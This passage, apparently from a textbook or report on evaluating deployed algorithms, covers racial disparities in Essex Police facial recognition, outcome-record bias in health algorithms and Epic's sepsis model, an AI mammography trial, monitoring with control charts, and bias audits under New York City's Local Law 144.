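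False alerts were again very rare. But Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people the system misidentified were Black, although only a quarter of the sample was Black. The Cambridge researchers thought chance alone was unlikely to explain this. If each misidentified person had a one-in-four chance of being Black, four or more out of six would be Black about 4% of the time. The finding depends on a single person, however, because three or more would be Black about 17% of the time.

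### Why the two tests differ

Face recognition identified 89% of people in one study and half in the other. Image conditions are a more likely cause of the difference than the threshold, which was 55 for both figures. NPL's volunteers walked past on bright summer days and had been told not to look down at their phones or bunch together. Their watchlist photographs were taken the same day and met the police standard for custody pictures. The Cambridge test took place in winter with the force's own vans and cameras, and the researchers designed it to resemble a real deployment. Real watchlists can also contain old or poor photographs, which would probably make identification even harder.

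Poor conditions can also widen the gap between groups without any change in the algorithm. Suppose that similarity scores follow a bell curve and that one group's scores are higher than another's by a quarter of a standard deviation. If about half of all people score above the threshold, the two groups' pass rates differ by ten percentage points. If 89% do, the difference is about five points, because most people in both groups score well above the threshold.

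NPL's results fit this explanation reasonably well. In its test, Black people were identified 3.2 points more often than white people, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1 to 7 points, which includes both no difference and a five-point gap. The studies therefore agree on the direction of the difference and disagree mainly on whether it is statistically significant. Sample size alone can't explain this disagreement, since the smaller study had the significant result.

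Some of the confusion comes from using "bias" for both kinds of error. The significant difference in the Cambridge study was among people who were on the watchlist, whereas most public concern is about police stopping innocent people. These problems call for opposite changes to the threshold. The Cambridge study suggested lowering it, which would find more people on the watchlist and could narrow the gap in identification. But in NPL's test, lowering the threshold from 55 to 40 raised the false positive rate for Black women from 0.8% to 10%.

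People also disagree about whether a higher identification rate is a disadvantage. Bland told Wilding and Booth that an offender who passes the cameras is more likely to be caught if they are Black, and that this warrants investigation. NPL considers false alerts more serious than missed identifications. However, Essex also uses the system to look for missing people, and the groups it identifies less often are less protected when it does.

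### The pause and the return to use

Essex paused its use of live recognition on 26 August 2025. Jennings records that the pause followed three false alerts in nine days, and also lists it among the force's responses to the Cambridge study. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly only about the possible bias. In March 2026, the public learned of the pause from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator.

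The force then had to choose between two studies that seemed to disagree. The Data Ethics Committee (2025), which advises public services in Essex, told it not to ignore either, and suggested bringing the two research teams together to explain the difference. The force also consulted Paul Taylor, the police's chief scientific adviser. Taylor advised against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional need, or above 55 because of the risk of missing dangerous offenders. A threshold of 51 would identify 1.7% more people, but Taylor doubted this was worth a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

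That increase appears to come from NPL's watchlist of 180,000. With a watchlist of 2,000 people, there would be about one extra false alert per 40,000 faces, so the case against a threshold of 51 is weaker in Essex than it appears from Taylor's figures. The force kept the threshold at 55.

In *Live Facial Recognition*, Essex Police acknowledges that both studies found the system better at identifying Black men, but concludes that neither found evidence of disproportionate false identification. This omits that four of the six people the system misidentified in Chelmsford were Black, and that NPL found significant differences at thresholds of 50 and below. It would be fairer to say that false alerts at a threshold of 55 are too rare for either study to settle the question.

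The force's explanation of its own false alerts is also incomplete. On its website, Essex Police attributes all four to poor-quality pictures, and it has since set a minimum face size for watchlist photographs. This explanation fits at least two of the cases. But the picture behind the alert on 26 August was more than twice the recommended file size. It showed a missing child in profile, and the match scored 75, so neither a threshold of 63 nor a check on file size would have prevented the alert. NPL's test used front-facing photographs and had no false alert above 61.

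According to Jennings, the force scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments before the pause. That total gives a rate of one false alert per 650,000 faces. The total on the website is just over 108,000, which gives a rate of one per 27,000. The larger total is more plausible, because the force scanned 39,401 faces in a single deployment in October 2024. Both rates are well within the guidance.

Essex Police resumed deployments in April 2026. Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* reports Corsight's figures for the first 22 deployments: 353,000 faces, 173 alerts, 57 arrests and no false matches. By the rule of three, these figures support a false alert rate below about one in 118,000, if the faces count as independent trials. But the force's log for one deployment shows an incorrect intervention and no incorrect alert.

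These records can't show whether the system still misses half of the people it should find, because nobody knows which wanted people walked past without an alert. The force says its records of alerts, interventions and arrests show no disparity between groups, but it doesn't routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists. It therefore can't tell whether a group receives more alerts because the system recognises its members more easily or because more of them are on the list.

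The laboratory and street results may also be out of date, because Corsight says it has changed the algorithm to reduce the gap in identification. The conclusions about a threshold of 55 would not apply at other settings, and the force's rules (Essex Police, 2026) allow an officer to lower the threshold for a particular deployment with a written justification. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, objects that Essex deployed the system before testing it. The force did run a small trial with its own officers in July 2024, but both independent studies came after deployment began.

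The Data Ethics Committee recommended regular testing suited to the local community. To do this, the force could occasionally add volunteers' photographs to the watchlist, including some old or poor-quality ones, send the volunteers past the vans, and record whom the system missed.

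## Outcome records, clinical trials and monitoring

Hospitals, employers and police forces can check an AI system against their own outcome records, which pair the system's prediction for each person with what later happened. These records cover real use on a scale few experiments can match. However, some outcomes are missing from them, and the system's output may have changed others.

### How records mislead

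A company that uses a résumé screener can compare its new employees' scores with how well they do the job. It can't do this for rejected applicants, because they never did the job. If the screener turns away 40 qualified people, the company's records won't show those mistakes. The company could find some of them by interviewing a random sample of the people the screener rejected.

When doctors act on a correct warning and prevent the harm, the warning can look like a false alarm in the records. Suppose a tool flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra care, and doctors act on the warnings and prevent half of these cases. The records show only 20 deteriorations, so the PPV, the share of flags that prove correct, seems to be 20% instead of 40%. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, warn that such interventions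 complicate any later check of a model. If the hospital retrains the model on these records, it may rate similar patients as low risk.

The bias can also make a system look more accurate than it is. If a warning prompts a doctor to order the tests and drugs that define a diagnosis, the warning helps produce the outcome it predicted.

Statistical methods can partly correct for these effects. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends predicting what would happen to a patient under a stated treatment. This requires data on whatever influenced the choice of treatment. A hospital can avoid the influence of warnings by running a tool without showing its scores to staff, but such a silent test can't show whether the warnings would help anyone.

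### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

US health systems use algorithms to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. They had the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, along with the algorithm's inputs, scores and target. Outside researchers rarely get this much access to a commercial product.

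The algorithm did not use race and predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. Its cost predictions were roughly calibrated. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who compared the scores only with costs would have found little wrong.

Black patients were more ill than white patients with the same score. At the score that automatically qualified patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes at the same score, so the gap didn't depend only on counts of diagnoses. Because Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year than that of white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, an accurate forecast of cost understated how ill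 Black patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the lower cost reflects barriers to care, mistrust and discrimination.

To measure how the choice of target affects which patients an algorithm selects, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the same data and changed only the outcome each one predicted. The table describes the patients each algorithm placed in its top 3%.

| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
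|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those ranked highest-risk. This group accounted for more of the illness but less of the spending, so the better target depends on the programme's purpose.

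In a simulation, Obermeyer and colleagues replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which no algorithm could know in advance, so the 26.7% in the table is probably a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

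Doctors made the final enrolment decisions but corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, compared with the 18.3% expected if the programme had picked at random from patients with the same scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Because these scores were calculated from past records, the result doesn't show how many more Black patients then received extra care, or whether the care helped them.

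### Epic's sepsis warnings

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and delays in treatment make death more likely. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health record software to many US hospitals, released a tool that predicts sepsis. The tool scores each patient every 15 minutes and warns staff when the score passes a threshold. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested Epic's tool on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital. They used the AUROC to measure how well it separated patients with sepsis from those without. Like the discrimination measure for AI agents, the AUROC is calculated from pairs. It is the share of pairs in which the patient with sepsis has a higher score than the patient without. The tool's AUROC was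 0.63, whereas guessing gives 0.5 and Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report that the tool had a true positive rate of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% in that test. Sepsis occurred in 7% of admissions, so in every 1,000 admissions the tool would have flagged about 23 of the 70 patients with sepsis and about 170 without it.

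Different definitions of sepsis explain part of the disagreement with Epic. One of the researchers did not think Epic's analysis was wrong but objected that it defined sepsis by billing codes alone, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Later tests elsewhere gave similar results to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and got an AUROC of 0.65. Results differed between hospitals by far more than chance would produce. The tool did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the university's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

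### Tests of the revised sepsis tool

Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can train on their own patients. Three studies from 2026 show that it is more accurate, although most of its warnings are still false alarms. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it in four health systems. Dutta and colleagues ran it silently at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern United States. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) also ran it silently, without local training, at three Boston-area hospitals.

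| Study | Hospital visits | Staff saw warnings | AUROC per visit | True positive rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues | 227,091 | Yes | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 198,494 | No | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 31,951 | No | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

Wong and colleagues also ran the original version in the background on the same patients, which makes the comparison fair. The original version's AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new version did better in every health system.

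The same study shows why a hospital can't simply copy another's settings. To find 60% of sepsis cases, the threshold had to be 14 at Michigan but 37 at Emory, a group of hospitals in Atlanta. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against relying on their scores. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the share found there falls to 42%.

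Results also depend on which outcome the researchers choose. Dutta and colleagues compared the same scores with three standard definitions of sepsis. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, and the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.94.

A warning is of little use once a doctor suspects sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, an early step in checking for sepsis, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They write in their discussion that performance did not fall significantly before doctors recognised sepsis, which is hard to reconcile with this result. However, excluding scores from after the first order for blood cultures or antibiotics made little difference. When Wong and colleagues used the earliest of all these orders as the cutoff, the AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

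The measured accuracy of sepsis warnings depends heavily on whether the evaluation counts patients or individual scores. Most studies measure whether a patient's highest score passed the threshold, but staff receive warnings one at a time throughout a patient's stay. When Tuttle and colleagues tested whether sepsis followed each score within eight hours, the AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and the number of false alerts per true one rose from 6 to 24. Muting repeat alerts for eight hours lowered the AUROC to 0.53, perhaps because an early false alert muted a later correct one. Other studies found smaller drops. The AUROC for individual scores was 0.84 at Mass General Brigham, so local training may help, but the studies also averaged the scores differently.

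The main definition of sepsis in all three studies requires orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated counts as not having it. In the study by Wong and colleagues, staff saw the warnings and may have ordered more cultures and antibiotics in response, which would make the tool look more accurate. The researchers think this effect was small, because sepsis rates did not change and the original version had already been sending warnings.

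None of this shows whether the warnings save lives. Dutta and colleagues cite a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying from sepsis in hospital fell by 44% once staff began receiving alerts. They caution that greater awareness may have led staff to record milder cases. For example, if 20 of 100 sepsis patients die, the death rate is 20%. If doctors also diagnose 50 patients with mild sepsis, all of whom survive, the rate falls to 13% with the same number of deaths.

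### A randomised trial in breast screening

A randomised trial avoids this problem because it follows both groups over the same period and assigns the new system at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial of AI in Swedish breast screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists should read it and helped them spot cancers. Women joined the trial between April 2021 and December 2022, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

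The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. The interval cancer rates in the table come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the true and false positive rates come from a summary by the medical reference service epocrates.

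| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | about 6.4 | about 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| True positive rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The rates of cancers found at screening can be calculated from the other figures. In the AI group, for example, the 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women were 19.5% of all cancers, so screening found the other 6.4 per 1,000. This agrees with the 29% increase in detection reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*. That headline is misleading, because there were fewer interval cancers with AI. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do.

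The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference was only 11 cases (82 against 93), which chance could easily produce. The researchers designed the trial to show that AI was not worse by more than a set margin, and the result met that test.

Randomisation made the two groups alike on average, even in ways nobody measured, so the higher detection rate must come from the new way of reading mammograms or from chance. The trial also followed the women whose mammograms looked clear, so it could count missed cancers. A hospital that followed up only the women it recalled for more tests would know about its false alarms but not the cancers it missed.

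It is unclear from the trial how much the extra detection helped. Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers than it would have at the other group's rate, but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found before the next screening. Some would have grown and needed harsher treatment later, while others might never have caused harm. Encouragingly, the AI group had fewer invasive and fewer large interval cancers. Longer follow-up is needed to show whether fewer women die when AI is used in screening.

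The result applies to the combination of software from 2021 and 2022, triage, and Swedish radiologists. A clinic that uses a newer version, or lets one radiologist read every mammogram, can't assume the same result. Where a trial isn't practical, *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* describes statistical methods for estimating a tool's effect from records, and the conditions under which each fails.

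### Monitoring inputs and outputs

The trial's main results came out more than four years after the first women joined. A deployer needs to notice problems much sooner, so it has to keep measuring the system in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys the practice for NIST, drawing on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is dependable, how people interact with it, security, legal compliance and wider effects on society.

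Participants agreed that monitoring is necessary but said that accepted methods, baselines and thresholds for action are lacking. The report collects experts' opinions and doesn't test any method, so it is better evidence of what practitioners find difficult than of what works.

The quickest check is to compare current inputs with those from when the system was tested. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts inputs into categories and adds up

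(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

for each category. If scanned files rise from 10% of résumés to 30%, the index is 0.2 × ln(3) − 0.2 × ln(0.7/0.9), or 0.27. Lenders, who use the index to monitor credit scores, often treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift.

The deployer can make this comparison before outcomes are known, but a shift in inputs may be harmless. A system can also get worse even when its inputs look the same, for instance if an employer changes what it wants from recruits. The deployer therefore needs people to check a random sample of outputs, including rejections. Complaints are a poor substitute because only some users send them. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops expected pop-up surveys to draw replies mainly from unhappy people.

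Correct answers may also arrive late. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome in the meantime. For example, a hospital with a tool that predicts 30-day survival could check how well it predicts survival to day five. Five-day survival is a stand-in for 30-day survival, as cost was for illness, so the hospital should check from time to time that the two still agree.

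Dutta and colleagues calculated the sepsis tool's AUROC every week for nearly six months and found no drift. But the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if every score rose by ten points, while the number of warnings could jump. A hospital should therefore also track how many warnings staff receive.

### Control limits

Error rates vary from month to month by chance, so a deployer needs a rule for when to investigate. A control chart plots each month's rate against a limit, usually two or three standard errors from the baseline.

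Suppose the company checks 400 of the résumé screener's rejections each month, and that 5% have been wrong in the past. The standard error is

√(0.05 × 0.95/400) = 1.09 percentage points,

so the upper limit at two standard errors is 7.2%, or 28.7 errors. If the true error rate rises to 7%, the company should expect 28 errors in a month, which is within the limit. It has about a 45% chance of seeing 29 or more and raising the alarm. If it rejects 10,000 people a month, 200 more qualified applicants will lose out every month until someone notices.

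A limit at three standard errors would make false alarms very rare, but the company would take seven months on average to detect the rise. Checking about 1,060 cases a month, with the limit at two standard errors, would give an 80% chance of detecting it in the first month. Combining several months' results would require fewer checks each month. After three months at 7%, the company would expect 84 errors in 1,200 cases, more than three standard errors above the 60 expected at 5%. These calculations treat the 5% baseline as exact, but if it comes from a small sample, the limit is uncertain too.

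An overall chart can also hide a problem that affects one group. If 40 of the 400 cases come from older applicants and the error rate for those cases triples to 15%, the expected total rises only from 20 errors to 24. A separate chart for older applicants would probably reveal the change. However, each extra chart adds false alarms, as extra comparisons do in any fairness test.

An alarm is useful only if somebody acts on it. Some participants in the NIST workshops were unsure what should happen after monitoring detects an anomaly. The company could decide in advance to check a second, larger sample after an alarm, and to have recruiters read every résumé themselves if that sample confirms the problem.

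### Unannounced model updates

A vendor can change a model it hosts without telling the companies that use it. Rao and colleagues list rapid vendor releases among the main barriers to monitoring. A deployer can look for such changes by running the same test cases every day. Because the inputs stay the same, a lasting change in the answers must come from the system.

A fixed set can also reveal smaller changes than a new sample each month. Suppose the screener gets 20 of 400 fixed cases wrong before an update and 28 wrong afterwards, the same rise from 5% to 7% that the control chart could miss. If ten cases went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right, McNemar's test, which the matched-pair experiments used, gives

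(|10 − 2| − 1)²/12 = 4.1.

This is just above the test's 5% cut-off of 3.84. A deployer that runs the test daily would get a false alarm every few weeks, so it should repeat the run before acting. It also needs to know how many answers normally change between two runs of the same model.

The fixed set can't detect changes in the applicants, so the company still has to check live decisions. It should also record which model version produced each decision, if the vendor provides that information, so staff can find and review the affected cases after a bad update. Some vendors let customers stay on a dated version of a model for a time, so a deployer can test the next version before switching.

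## Bias audits required by New York City law

New York City's Local Law 144 forbids employers to use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit. The City Council passed the law in 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. No other jurisdiction had required bias audits of commercial algorithms before, and most organisations decide for themselves how to check an AI system and whether to disclose the results. The law sets no pass mark, however, and largely leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them.

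### Which tools the law covers

The law covers any process based on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produces a simplified output, such as a score or a recommendation, and that replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase narrowly. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer falls under the law if it relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. The law therefore applies to a company that uses the résumé screener to reject everyone who scores below 70, but it may not apply to one whose recruiters treat the score as one of several equal factors.

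An employer that uses a covered tool must hire an auditor with no financial interest in the outcome, post the results on its website, and tell candidates that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) explains that the employer has to offer an alternative only where another law already requires one, for example for some disabled applicants. The right to opt out that DLA Piper describes as part of the notice is therefore limited.

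These duties fall on employers, not on the vendors that build most of the tools, because the city has no authority over software firms based elsewhere. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so a single continuing violation could cost up to $547,500 a year. The law doesn't make clear whether each tool, job advertisement or applicant counts as a separate violation.

The audit has to compare groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. It doesn't have to cover age or disability, and auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. An employer could publish an audit showing that its tool selects women half as often as men and still comply with Local Law 144, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

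### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The figure at the centre of each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give the example of a job with 100 male and 100 female applicants, in which the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The men's ratio is 1, and the women's is

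0.40/0.50 = 0.8.

Under the four-fifths rule, which comes from 1978 federal guidelines, US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection procedure has an adverse impact, meaning that it puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. The tool in the example just passes. If it had advanced one fewer woman, her group's ratio would have been 0.78. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb".

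Local Law 144 requires only the ratios, which do not account for sample size. With 100 people in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of ten points or more about 16% of the time. With 1,000 in each group, it would almost never do so, but the ratio would be 0.8 in both cases. Federal guidance therefore also includes statistical significance as a consideration, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues note in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026).

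A ratio can also look reassuring because it compares how often people advance rather than how often they are rejected. If 95 of 100 men and 80 of 100 women advance, the women's ratio is 0.84, but the tool rejects women four times as often as men. For a few tools, being selected is the unfavorable outcome. Gerchick and colleagues found audits of a plagiarism detector, which "selected" people it suspected of cheating.

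Some tools give a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) argue in *Local Law 144* that this measure can't reliably detect bias because it misses differences elsewhere in the range of scores. They worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits. For example, if 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median of 60, the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 80, and 20 of the men and 10 of the women do, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.5.

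### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits because the city keeps no central list of them. They found 44 reports, published between July 2023 and early November 2024, which contained 116 audits of particular tools and positions. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Audits with at least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% |
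| Audits with at least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% |
| Audits missing race or sex for some applicants | 83% |
| Audits with no identifiable date when the employer first used the tool | 86% |
| Audits with no identifiable job or position | 62% |
| Reports based on records of real applicants | 75% |
| Reports based on test data | 16% |

An audit reports many ratios, some of them for small groups, so one can easily fall below 0.8 by chance. The 53% figure therefore doesn't show that half of the tools discriminate. All of the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues counted the comparisons by sex, by race and by both as separate sets of results, and 23% of the sets included a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of those, a non-white group had less than four-fifths of the white group's rate. The rest showed no clear pattern.

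Each ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so it should never exceed 1. Most of the reported ratios above 1 came from audits of HireVue's hiring tools by DCI Consulting Group, whose method of combining data sometimes made a different group the point of comparison. This makes ratios from different auditors hard to compare.

The rules allow auditors to use test data when they have too few records of real applicants for a statistically significant result. In at least one audit, the scores came from a random number generator. Random scores don't depend on race or sex, so in a large sample every group will have an impact ratio close to 1, however biased the tool is. Another set of test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Invented applicants can provide good evidence, as they do in matched-pair experiments on résumé screening, but only if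 the tool itself scores them.

Audits are also hard to follow over time. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some employers may have stopped using the tool, so they needed no new audit. Others posted the new report at the same web address, which erased the old one.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Applicants often decline to state their race or sex, and some employers never ask. An audit leaves these people out of its ratios and reports only how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference they could make. If *s* of a group's *n* known members advanced, and *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between

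*s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*).

Both limits are calculated as if all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The lower limit is the group's selection rate if none of them advanced, and the upper limit is its rate if they all did. Dividing each limit by the rate of the most selected group gives the limits on the ratio.

Suppose that, in the example with 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the tool also assessed 20 people of unknown sex. The men's rate in the table stays at 50%.

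| The 20 unknown applicants | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All women, none advanced | 40 of 120 = 33% | 0.67 |
| All women, all advanced | 60 of 120 = 50% | 1.00 |
| Half women, none of these women advanced | 40 of 110 = 36% | 0.73 |
| Half women, all of these women advanced | 50 of 110 = 45% | 0.91 |

The true ratio behind the published 0.8 could therefore be anywhere from 0.67, well below the four-fifths mark, to 1, which is equality. Among the audits that disclosed how many applicants' group was unknown, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 under this assumption.

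The applicants who left the question blank probably did not all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of groups as the applicants who answered, as in the last two rows of the table, the share of ratios that could have been below 0.8 falls to 28%. Gerchick and colleagues doubt this milder assumption too, because research suggests that people who withhold the information differ from those who give it. For the smallest groups, such as Native Hawaiian applicants, even a few blanks mean the ratio could take almost any value.

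An auditor could narrow the range with little extra work by also reporting how many of the applicants of unknown sex advanced, which the law doesn't require. If 9 of the 20 advanced, the women's ratio would be 0.82 with all 20 counted as women and 0.81 with all 20 counted as men. It would drop to 0.67 only if the 9 who advanced were all men and the 11 who didn't were all women.

### Data pooled from several employers

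An auditor may combine records from several employers that use the same tool. According to Wright and colleagues, the employer that posts the audit is supposed to contribute its own records. Gerchick and colleagues found that readers usually couldn't tell how much of the data came from that employer, and they think some audits may have used none of its data. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington appear to have posted some of the same results for HireVue tools. Employers set different cut-offs, so the same tool can produce very different ratios at two companies.

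Pooling data across jobs can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for one job, and 30 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women for another. The impact ratio is 0.6 for each job, with women disadvantaged in the first and men in the second, but it is 1 in the combined data. Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in neither job, if women mostly apply for the job that accepts a smaller share of its applicants.

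Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling data across positions can hide disparities in individual positions. They obtained about 4.2 million applications that the vendor pymetrics had screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022, using online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. Pymetrics had tried to remove bias from every model it built. In the pooled data, the tools recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But 10.6% of individual positions had a ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants that was also statistically significant after correction for the number of positions tested. About a quarter of all applications from Black candidates went to those positions.

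Federal guidelines judge each job separately, whereas New York's example calculation seems to combine all jobs. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure bias for each position. This is sound advice for jobs with thousands of applicants, but it isn't always possible. A firm that receives six applications from Black candidates for a post can learn almost nothing from their selection rate alone, which is a good reason to allow pooling. An audit could report both the pooled and per-job figures, with the number of applicants included in each.

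### What a ratio shows about discrimination

With complete data from an employer's own applicants, an impact ratio shows whether groups had different outcomes when a tool was in real use, which no laboratory experiment can show. It doesn't show whether the tool was accurate. The résumé screener in the tests of bias corrections passed 125 of 500 men and 115 of 500 women, a ratio of 0.92, which is well above 0.8, but it missed 25% of the qualified women and only 15% of the qualified men. When groups have different base rates, a tool can also satisfy other fairness measures and still have a ratio far below 0.8.

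A low ratio also does not prove illegal discrimination. Under federal law it can justify an investigation and count as evidence in court, but an employer can defend a procedure that the job requires. The outcome then depends largely on whether another procedure would have served the employer as well with less effect on the group. Bommasani and colleagues could not determine this for pymetrics because they could not see which alternative models the company might have built. The federal position has also become less certain since a 2025 executive order called into question the idea of liability for unequal effects.

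Each audit covers one tool, but applicants may be assessed by several tools and a recruiter. The audits also can't show whether the same people are rejected everywhere they apply. In the pymetrics data, 4% of those who applied for ten positions were not recommended for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. Because the law requires no figures for human recruiters, an applicant who sees a poor impact ratio can't tell whether a human recruiter would have been fairer.

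Some auditors do more than the law requires. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) treats checks on a company's governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for a rigorous analysis of the ratios, on the grounds that mathematics alone misses much of the harm. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

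That freedom has led to some overconfident claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its features "are not influenced by any biases", although the public version omitted the number of applicants in each group. An auditor declared that tools had "passed" when most of the applicants' demographic data were missing. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

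### Employers that publish nothing

Wright and colleagues tried to find out how many employers were publishing their audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a determined job seeker might. The search and a follow-up survey found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit. Most of the employers studied hire Cornell graduates, so the rate could be different among shops or warehouses.

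These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer that posted no audit may not use such a tool, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be hiding a bad result, and outsiders can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them. Another employer posted an audit with a statement that the law didn't cover its tool.

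Employers can reasonably complain about the law's definition of a covered tool, because it depends on how much weight recruiters give a score, which is hard to measure and may vary between recruiters. But the vagueness also makes it easy for employers to claim that their tools are exempt. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts for *Auditing Work* and concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt.

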